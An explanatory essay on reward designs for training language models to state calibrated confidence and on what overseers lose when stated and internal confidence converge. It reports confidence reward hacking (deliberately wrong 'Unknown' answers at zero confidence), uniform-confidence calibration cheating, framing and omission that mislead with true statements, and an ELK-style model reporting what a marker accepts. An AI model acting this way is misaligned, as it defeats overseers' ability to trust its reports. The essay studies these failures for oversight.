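Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each training question, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer, and a confident error scores the same as a hesitant one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a Brier penalty to this score and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

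Under RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain that answer is, and a confidence c between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the answer key and sets z to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

A right answer given with confidence c = 1 receives a reward of 1, and a wrong one receives −1. At c = 0, the reward is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Damani and colleagues had the model write 32 responses to each question, and each update reinforced the responses whose reward was above the average for that question.

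To see which c pays best, suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

E[R] = p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c²

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to c is 2p − 2c. It is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so the expected reward is highest at c = p. If p is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 0.95 gives about 0.24. This maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

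A finished answer is either right or wrong, so p has to describe the model's uncertainty. In practice, p is the share of right answers among cases the model can't tell apart. Token probabilities, repeated answers and hidden states don't appear in the formula. If a probe reads 0.40 on a group of answers that are right 70% of the time, RLCR pushes stated confidence toward 0.70, which is the accurate figure but creates a gap of 0.30 between stated confidence and the probe's reading.

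Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward as RLCR in a different way. They considered a user who accepts an answer only if its stated confidence c is at least t. An accepted answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong. A rejected answer scores 2t − 1, which is what an answer with probability t of being right would score on average. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives 2cz − c², where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.70 is thus scored as accepted by every user whose threshold is 0.70 or lower, and as rejected by the rest. Wu and colleagues had first tried the more obvious approach of putting t in the prompt and rewarding the model for declining to answer when it should, but its refusals hardly changed with t.

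RLCR worked well on the questions used for training. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. With the correctness reward alone, the model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. With RLCR, it had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the correctness reward alone). Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

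On six other datasets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, much lower than the correctness-trained model's 0.46 but still a large error for anyone relying on the model's stated confidence. The RLCR model also sometimes gave mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

The same experiment shows why token probability can be a weak check on a reasoning model. In the correctness-trained model, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.36, about as bad as stated confidence, because the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning. An overseer comparing the two measures would often have found only a small gap, because both were inflated. Token probability still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

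### A harsher penalty for near-certainty

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) instead used a logarithmic reward. An answer given with confidence c earns log(c) if it is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p log(c) + (1 − p) log(1 − c). Its derivative, p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero at c = p, so the model does best by reporting p, as under RLCR.

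The logarithmic reward penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier reward. When a model raises its stated confidence in a wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.99, the Brier penalty grows from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. At a stated confidence of 1, the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues cap it by treating the most extreme reports as slightly less extreme.

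The method also separates the answer from the confidence. Llama-3-8B first answers a trivia question. Training then treats this answer as fixed and adjusts only how the model generates its confidence, an integer from 0 to 10. RLCR trains both at once, so the model can learn to reason while it learns to judge its reasoning, but it can also improve its calibration score by changing its answers.

### When a wrong answer pays better

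Consider a reward consisting of the Brier penalty alone. A model can earn a perfect score by answering every question wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. RLCR's extra point for a right answer removes this incentive, but only if the penalty isn't too heavy. If a developer multiplies the Brier penalty by k, the best expected reward for an honest attempt becomes

p − k × p(1 − p)

For k = 1 this is p², which is never negative. For k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is more than the model can expect from an honest attempt at any question it is more likely than not to get wrong. With a logarithmic penalty and one point for correctness, an honest attempt breaks even when p is about 0.65. Damani and colleagues proved that no fixed bonus for correctness can remove the problem when the penalty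 is an uncapped logarithm.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B using different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some sources missing. The table gives the resulting accuracy by question difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
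|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic reward | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's number of right answers by about 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This fits the formula, under which giving up earns a higher reward only when p is low. Some responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The damage also varied with the training data. The doubled penalty had almost no effect on accuracy with one set of maths problems but reduced it to nearly zero with another.

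A developer who tracked only calibration could mistake this for success, because a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. The developer might also attribute the fall in accuracy on hard questions to a lack of ability. A developer can detect the problem by comparing the model's accuracy with that of a model trained on correctness alone, as Tan and colleagues did.

A reward that resists hacking can still favour errors in one direction. Under RLCR, misreporting lowers the reward by (c − p)² on average, so a figure 0.2 too high is penalised as much as one 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues also built rewards that peak at c = p but penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models' errors mostly shifted away from the more heavily penalised direction. A trained model's average confidence gap may therefore partly reflect its developer's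 choice of reward.

### Confidence figures the model rarely states

The derivation for RLCR identifies the best confidence figure but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model generates, so a model that almost never states 0.50 gets almost no feedback on how well 0.50 would have done. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, express this as a formula. If a model states confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the push that training gives to that value is

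πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating value i and J is the average reward over all the values the model might state.

Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right, and the model can state only 0.50 or 0.95 as its confidence. The Brier penalty clearly favors 0.50. If the model states each figure half the time, training's push toward 0.50 is about 0.051. If it states 0.95 in 99% of its responses, the push falls to about 0.002. Training therefore corrects a more fixed habit more slowly.

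Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three recent open models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. The models also gave high confidence to wrong answers. When the researchers trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model had shifted among a few high figures until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but it hadn't learned to give the lower figures to answers that were more likely to be wrong. On a harder maths benchmark, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

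Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise under RLCR. They started from a base model without reasoning training, so its behavior may have been easier to change, but they also used different questions.

If a model states nearly the same confidence for every answer, the gap between stated and internal confidence gives an overseer no more information than internal confidence alone, because the gap is largest where internal confidence is lowest. Training could then bring the average gap close to zero and still leave stated confidence useless for finding errors.

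Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of confidence levels a model states before reinforcement learning begins. It uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example text. The original model writes 50 responses to each question, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 40 of the 50 are right, each right response gets 0.90 and each wrong one gets 0.40, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.80. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning only in the right ones. CalibSFT improved both calibration and resolution for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

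### Matching success rates across repeated answers

*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning alone. It trains the model to state its confidence after its answer. The target is the percentage of the model's own sampled answers that are right, in steps of 10 from 0 to 100. Only the confidence tokens count toward the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

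This target resembles agreement across samples, an internal measure an overseer might use, but it also requires an answer key. The two differ most when a model repeats a misconception. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, agreement is 1 and the success rate is 0. Successful training would make the model state a confidence near 0, so stated confidence minus agreement would be almost −1. An overseer looking only for stated confidence above internal confidence would ignore that gap, though the low stated confidence would itself be a good warning.

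*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this kind of training on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and registered the design and success criteria before collecting evaluation data. The model initially stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions, although only 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes on its hidden states reached up to 0.837, so the hidden states contained much better information about which answers were right.

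Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The registered plan then kept only the questions on which the model's most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training it on false statements. But most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always writing 95%. As a result, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%, and the study stopped there, as its registered rules required.

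Cacioli then restored the 893 excluded questions, most of which had a target of 5%, and trained again. AUROC on the evaluation questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets reached only 0.501, which indicates that the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. Since Cacioli devised the repair after seeing the failure and tested it on one small model with one random seed, the improvement needs replication.

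The repaired model was also poorly calibrated. It almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and it was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%. In effect, it had learned to sort answers into two groups and exaggerate the difference between them, probably because 84.6% of the training questions had either zero or ten correct samples.

Accuracy remained low after the repair, at 49.7%. The training data now included wrong answers, but these can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy had fallen just as far when Cacioli excluded them. The change in answers makes the confidence result harder to interpret, since the model may partly have moved toward answers that are easier to judge. Cacioli fitted the probes only to the original model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's internal signals changed along with its stated confidence.

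### Matching an internal score

Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Sampling to Cognition* that a success rate is too crude a target because it ignores how a model goes wrong. A model that gives ten different wrong answers and one that gives the same wrong answer ten times both have a success rate of 0, but the first is confused and the second holds a firm false belief. Their method, CogAlign, trains stated confidence toward a score called CogConf that distinguishes these cases.

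To compute CogConf, they sample ten answers to a question and group the wrong ones by meaning. They then measure how widely the errors are spread, using an entropy H that is 0 when all the errors agree and 1 when all ten samples are different errors. If S is the share of right answers and A the share of refusals such as "I don't know", then

CogConf = 0.25 × (1 − A) × (1 − H), if no answer is right

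CogConf = S + 0.25 × (1 − S) × H, if at least one is right

In the second case, H also counts refusals as a kind of error. Ten identical wrong answers give a CogConf of 0.25, and ten different wrong answers give 0. If seven answers are right and the other three share one error, the score is 0.70. If the three errors all differ, the score is about 0.74, on the reasoning that the right answer has no strong rival.

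The reward is 1 − 2 × |c − CogConf|, where c is the model's stated confidence, plus 0.25 if the answer is right. Li and colleagues describe CogConf as the model's internal confidence, but it is mostly a success rate, and calculating it requires the answer key. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, agreement across samples would be 1, but CogConf would be 0.25. CogConf is also calculated per question, so right and wrong answers to the same question share the same target.

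CogAlign lowered average ECE from 25.4% to 6.4% and raised AUROC from 56.5% to 67.3%. On the two datasets that supplied the training questions, Llama-3-8B had an ECE of 7.5% with CogAlign, 9.8% with Bani-Harouni and colleagues' logarithmic reward, and 10.2% when trained toward the plain success rate. The adjustment for scattered errors helped, but only a little in that model.

A further test compared questions the model always got right with ones it always answered incorrectly, but with varying wrong answers. After training, average stated confidence fell from 9.91 to 9.14 out of 10 on the first group and from 9.29 to 5.44 on the second. The difference between the groups is much clearer, but 5.44 is still far too high for questions on which every sampled answer was wrong and CogConf is below 0.05. The test also left out repeated misconceptions, the errors an overseer would find hardest to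 detect by sampling. Li and colleagues don't report recalculating CogConf from the trained model's answers, so part of the remaining mismatch could have come from changes in those answers.

Two methods take their training target from a probe on the model's hidden states. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) describes the more extensively tested one, which shares a code repository and a pre-registration with the Gemma study. A linear probe estimates how likely an answer is to be right, and the model learns to state that estimate as its confidence. The experiments covered eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the models stated an average confidence of roughly 95% to 99%, while probes on seven of the eight had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88.

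After training, the stated confidence of models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. At 70 billion parameters, two-stage training closed 66% of the gap between stated confidence and the probe, but that result relies on the probabilities the model gave to the possible confidence figures. A user who saw only the figure the model wrote might benefit much less.

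Bani-Harouni and colleagues objected that training on constructed targets limits a model to the quality of those targets. Recovery rates above 100% suggest that this limit isn't strict for ranking answers, at least when the target comes from a simple linear probe. The objection is stronger where the probe is wrong. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar experiment on two families of reasoning models, in which a probe scored the models' own responses and its scores replaced the confidence figures in the training text. Neither the probe nor the trained model detected wrong answers that the model gave consistently. In those cases, the stated confidence and the probe's score agree, so the gap between them doesn't reveal the error.

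The abstract of *Making LLMs Say What They Know* gives the probes' performance on the original models but not on the trained ones. It is therefore unclear whether the model only learned to report hidden states that stayed the same, or whether training changed what the probe measures. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* examines internal states after a related kind of training and finds that those behind the confidence report carry more information about the answer's uncertainty.

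Some training aims to make a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* ranks a model's candidate responses partly by how well the model judged its own performance, and reports more faithful expressions of uncertainty without a loss of accuracy. A model trained this way could still state a misconception confidently if its internal confidence in it were high.

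### Rewarding confidence that sounds right

Developers also shape stated confidence without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Leng and colleagues (2024), cited by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, found that standard reward models give higher scores to answers that express high confidence. The language model can therefore raise its reward by sounding surer, regardless of how likely it is to be right. Similarly, Asad and colleagues' annotators usually chose the more committed of two deceptive responses.

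Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections to make the reward favour confidence that matches correctness. Neither changed calibration much when Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared them on trivia questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.346 for the untrained model and 0.326 and 0.361 for the corrected versions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues were testing a rival method, so their figures may understate how well these corrections can work.

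Other methods deliberately include the audience's reaction in the training target. According to Bani-Harouni and colleagues, *When to Trust LLMs* (2024) rewards stated confidence that matches human preference ratings, so a well-liked answer should get a high confidence figure even if the raters missed an error in it. LACIE (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) trains a speaker model according to how confident a second model, playing a listener, judges it to be. That could make verbal hedges easier to understand, but it ties their meaning to one simulated listener.

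Training on rater approval could also favour a uniform, moderate tone. Suppose a model states 0.95 confidence in two answers whose P(True) readings are 0.90 and 0.30. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.65, which average 0.35. If raters like measured language and training teaches the model to state 0.60 for everything, the gaps become −0.30 and 0.30, which average zero. The model sounds more thoughtful, and the average suggests that the gap has closed, but the model still states the same confidence for both answers despite their different P(True) readings. The training used neither the answer key nor any internal measure of confidence.

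### What each target does to the gap

In the table, "loss" also covers any reward used in place of a loss. An effect is direct if training itself penalises the gap between stated confidence and an internal measure.

| Target for stated confidence | What enters the loss | Does training optimise the gap directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (RLCR, logarithmic reward) | Stated confidence and whether the answer is right | No. The gap shrinks only where internal confidence is also accurate |
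| Success rate across samples (Gemma study) | Stated confidence and the share of the model's samples that are right | Partly. It follows sample agreement except on repeated errors |
| CogConf (CogAlign) | Stated confidence, the share of right samples, the spread of errors, refusals, and whether the answer is right | Partly. It penalises distance from a score that combines sampling with the answer key |
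| Probe reading (probe-targeted fine-tuning) | Stated confidence and the reading of a probe fitted to known right and wrong answers | Yes, for that probe, including where the probe is wrong |
| Approval or tone (human feedback) | The preferences of raters, a reward model or a simulated listener | No. The average gap can still shrink if raters favour a moderate tone |

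## What an overseer loses when the gap closes

Training can narrow the confidence gap by changing the stated figure, the internal measure or the answer itself, and an overseer who sees only a smaller gap can't tell which changed. The overseer's loss varies greatly between these cases, and in some it is almost nothing. The argument for this starts from definitions and uses invented numbers rather than experimental results. The cited studies show only that some of its steps can happen in real models.

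### Four outcomes of training

Training may close the gap by making the stated figure reflect information already in the model's hidden states, which separated good answers from bad ones before training. Methods that train on a probe's scores, such as the one in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, are designed to do this. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that calibration training can have the same effect by improving how a late stage of the network turns an existing signal into a stated figure.

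The stated confidence may instead match the model's average accuracy without drawing on the internal estimate. This shrinks the average gap but not the gaps on individual answers. The Qwen3-8B model that Wang and colleagues trained came close to this when it learned to shift among a few high confidence figures.

Training can also change the internal measure, even if no one intends it to, because it updates the same network that produces the token probabilities and hidden states. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B's right and wrong answers were closer together after one common form of reinforcement learning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed expressions of doubt and also made the token probabilities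 more certain. Such changes aren't always harmful, since a model that has learned an answer should be more confident in it.

A model's stated confidence may become accurate while the misleading content moves into the response's wording or omissions. Stated and internal confidence both concern the model's claims, not the impression a reader takes away.

### Two calibrated models

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that have an answer key. Its internal confidence is 0.9 on half of the answers and 0.3 on the other half. This confidence is perfectly calibrated, so 450 answers in the first half and 150 in the second are correct. Before training, the model states 0.9 for every answer. One kind of training produces Model A, which states its internal confidence for each answer. Another produces Model B, which states 0.6 for every answer. Neither kind of training changes the answers or the internal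 confidence.

| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, stronger / weaker half | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Gap, stronger / weaker half | 0 / 0.60 | 0 / 0 | −0.30 / 0.30 |
| Average gap | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Both trained models are perfectly calibrated and both have an average gap of zero, but only Model B still has a gap on each answer. The Brier score also tells them apart. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected score is

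p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

Model A always has c = p, so its score is the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. Model B's c is 0.3 away from p on every answer, so its score is higher by 0.3², or 0.09. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists Model B's strategy among the ways to "cheat" calibration.

This extra 0.09 is an example of what Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call grouping loss, the loss from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. In their example, a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a 0.6 risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But everyone in one subgroup could have cancer, and only 20% of another. With real data, nobody knows the true probabilities, so the grouping loss can't be computed exactly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that splitting cases with the same score into groups and comparing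 the groups' success rates gives a lower bound on it.

An overseer could apply this test to Model B by splitting its answers according to the internal reading. One group would be right 90% of the time and the other 30%, so the internal measure must contain information that the stated figure omits. The test needs an answer key, but it can distinguish a report that expresses the internal estimate from one that only matches the model's average accuracy.

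Real models may show a subtler version of Model B. Xia and Ulmer simulated a confidence score that depends only on the question's difficulty, not the answer. Its ECE was perfect, and its AUROC was 0.83 because harder questions get more wrong answers. A good AUROC over a mixed set of questions therefore doesn't show that the model is assessing its own answer. A better test would be to compare the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question.

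### What the internal measure still contains

The gap is the difference between the model's stated and internal confidence, so it can't contain information about errors that those two values don't already provide. If training doesn't change the answers or the internal readings, those readings separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before. The overseer loses only the contrast between those readings and the stated confidence.

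In the example, suppose an overseer reviews every answer with a gap of at least 0.4. Before training, this rule selects the 500 weaker answers, which include 350 of the 400 errors. After training, it selects nothing from either model, because the gap on the weaker answers is now 0 for Model A and 0.30 for Model B. An overseer who had saved only the gap might conclude that the errors were gone. But a rule that selects every answer with an internal reading below 0.5 still finds the same 500 answers, including the 350 errors. For Model A, the stated confidence would work just as well, without access to the model's internals.

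A model's output can be uninformative even when its internal states are informative. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters that answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a balanced set, and so was right exactly half the time. A probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964. The experiment tested answers rather than confidence reports, but the same reasoning applies. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares 30 models, describes stated confidence as a lossy channel for internal confidence. On this view, better reporting conveys more of the internal information and needn't damage it.

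The gap between stated and internal confidence can help an overseer decide which doubtful answers to review first. Suppose two answers both have an internal reading of 0.1, but the model states 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. They are equally likely to be wrong, but a reader is much more likely to act on the one stated at 0.9. A wide gap also shows that something other than this internal estimate is setting the stated figure. Once the model's stated confidence expresses the internal estimate, there are no confidently stated but doubtful answers left to find this way.

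An overseer loses little when the gap closes if the internal measure was already poor. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which models gave an average probability of at least 0.95. Among these, agreement across samples barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, because the models kept repeating their errors. The entropy of the final layer's predictions did somewhat better, at 0.686 and 0.732.

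### Fifty answers that no one can check

An overseer might also have 50 answers to questions without an answer key, each with a stated confidence of 0.9 and an internal reading of 0.1. In one, a town asks whether an old bridge can carry heavier lorries for the next 30 years, and the model says it can. The low reading is a reason for concern, but it is weaker evidence than it would be on the other 1,000 answers, because no one has been able to test the measure on questions like these.

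| What training did | Stated | Internal | Gap | Alarm at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Report expresses the internal estimate on every question | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | No, but the figure warns the reader |
| Report expresses it only on checkable questions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Report fits average accuracy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Internal measure rises | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No |
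| Misleading content moves into wording or omissions | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No |

If the model learns to report its internal estimate on every question, the town reads that the bridge claim has a 10% chance of being right. The alarm doesn't go off, because there is no longer a gap between the model's stated and internal confidence. If the model learns to do this only on checkable questions, the 50 answers look the same as they did before training, and the overseer can still find them.

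A model that states 0.6 for everything misleads the town less than before, though 0.6 is still far too high. The alarm now flags these 50 answers but none of the 500 weaker ones, which may even make the uncheckable answers easier to notice.

The overseer loses the most if the internal measure rises. The bridge answer may be as poor as before, but neither the stated figure nor the internal reading shows it. Using the internal reading instead of the gap, which worked for Models A and B, doesn't help here. The overseer would need a second measure that training had not changed in the same way.

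If the model misleads by omission instead of making a false claim, the confidence readings can all be accurate. Suppose the model no longer claims that the bridge is safe, but writes that it passed its last inspection and that its builders designed it for heavy loads. Both statements are true, and the model states 0.9 confidence in them, which matches its internal reading. It leaves out the cracks in one of the supports, so the town still concludes that the bridge is safe.

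Models can produce this kind of response under ordinary instructions. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision. Each model summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with an aim such as increasing enrolment. The aim hardly changed which facts the models included. It shifted the balance between favourable and adverse facts by at most 0.03, on a scale where including every favourable fact and no adverse ones scores 1.

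The framing changed much more. A judge model scored each mention of a fact as 1 if its wording favoured the institution's aim, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the aim. The average score rose by between 0.15 and 0.30 when the model had an aim, and favourable facts also tended to come earlier. In the paper's example, calling an $8,900 maximum "just $8,900" makes the same amount sound smaller. The results show that a model has plenty of room to mislead with true statements, but Giannouris and colleagues did not study confidence training, so the results do not show that it pushes models to do this. They also suggest that in the bridge case a model would be more likely to mention the cracks late and mildly than to omit them.

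### Why training on checkable questions may not reach them

Developers can't score the 50 uncheckable answers without an answer key, so no training update penalises their gap of 0.8. The model's stated confidence in these answers will change only if something it learned elsewhere carries over.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it might not. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, using a model that predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal after the diamond is gone. The developers therefore train a "reporter" to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, from the predictor's internal state, but they can train it only on cases where people know the right answer.

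Two different reporters would have identical loss in this training because they give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's internal state indicates about the diamond, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice.

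Confidence training is similarly ambiguous, because a model could learn to state either the probability that its answer is right or the probability that a marker will accept it. With a perfect answer key, the two probabilities are equal, so the Brier penalty is the same whichever one the model states. On the bridge question, the marker has no key and can judge only whether the answer sounds plausible. A model that predicts the marker's verdict could then state 0.9 while its internal reading is 0.1, despite having been perfectly calibrated on all 1,000 training questions.

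Errors in the key make this worse. Suppose the key contains a popular mistake, and the model gives the same mistaken answer with an internal reading of 0.1. The marker accepts the answer, so the Brier penalty is 0.81 if the model states 0.1 and only 0.01 if it states 0.9. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that human mistakes favour the simulator.

The argument holds even if the model doesn't intend to deceive and training usually goes well. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would generalise honestly, but they were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case. A developer still can't tell from the training reward which kind of model training has produced, because both kinds earn the same reward.

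A different test may work for some answers the overseer can't check. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, which detects guilty knowledge without a confession. The overseer presents several possible answers and looks for internal signs that the model recognises one of them as correct. The overseer doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. For the bridge, the overseer would have to be able to list the possible answers, and the model would have to know the correct one.

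### How a small average can reassure wrongly

Suppose Model A reports honestly on the 1,000 checkable answers and still states 0.9 on the other 50. The average gap over all 1,050 is 50 × 0.8 / 1,050, or about 0.04. If the model also understated its confidence by 0.04 on each checkable answer, the average would be exactly zero. A developer who measures only questions with an answer key would leave out the 50. Listing the widest gaps for each type of question would be more informative than any average.

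Calibration error is also an average, so it can hide large differences between signals. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, a probe, and agreement among ten sampled answers. They tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and maths problems. The three signals had almost the same ECE, at 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst.

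Those figures come from different sets of questions, because some signals were missing for some models and tasks. The table covers the 842 questions that had all three signals. Resolution, a component of the Brier score, measures how much accuracy varies between levels of confidence. In the invented example, it is 0.09 for Model A and 0 for Model B.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
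| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error and the least resolution. Agreement had about twice the resolution and the best Brier score, despite the worst calibration error. Ghosh and colleagues had rescaled stated confidence to fit accuracy for each model and task. The rescaled values stayed close to the average success rate, much as Model B's do, and in nine of the ten model-task combinations they never exceeded 0.50.

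Stated confidence minus agreement averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The average is not very informative, since fitting one signal to accuracy will bring it close to any other roughly calibrated signal. Only 9 of the 842 answers had stated confidence above 0.5 and agreement below 0.5, and all 9 came from a single model and task. An alarm based on that combination would rarely have gone off because the rescaling kept stated confidence low, not because the model had learned to recognise its errors.

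The raw reports were also unstable. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. When they could pass instead of answering, and a wrong answer lost two points, they passed on 26.8% of those same questions. The study covers one family of small models, and its probes predicted whether a model's answers would agree, not whether they were right. But the same problem appears in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), where the calibration plots for stated and internal confidence on clear images looked the same, but the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence.

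### The case for closing the gap

If the gap closes because the model's stated confidence has moved to match its internal estimate, the training has succeeded. Before, the stated confidence was 0.9 when the internal estimate was 0.3. Keeping that gap for monitoring would leave users with false figures, and most users cannot read a model's internals. Miao and Ungar built a method that reads the internal accuracy estimate and steers the stated figure to match, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

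An overseer would lose almost nothing if some gaps closed. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's stated confidence in its forecasts ranked them as well as a probe did, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. But the stated figures were too high, and forecasts given 0.93 came true 70% of the time. Correcting the scale would shrink the gap without changing the ranking.

Honest confidence also seems compatible with capability. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests recent models on scientists' real requests, found overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. A GPT-5.6 model overclaimed in 9.7% of assessments and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, though their overall scores were nearly the same. The results don't show whether any particular training choice caused the difference.

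In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from a model's explanations whether its answers were right. With the default wording, people's judgements had AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, against 0.75 to 0.78 for the model's internal confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched internal confidence (such as "I am not sure" for low confidence), people's judgements improved in calibration and resolution. Their own answers didn't become more accurate, since most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

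Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. So the rest of a response can weaken the effect of even an honest hedge, and a developer who corrects only the stated confidence may leave much of the misplaced trust intact.

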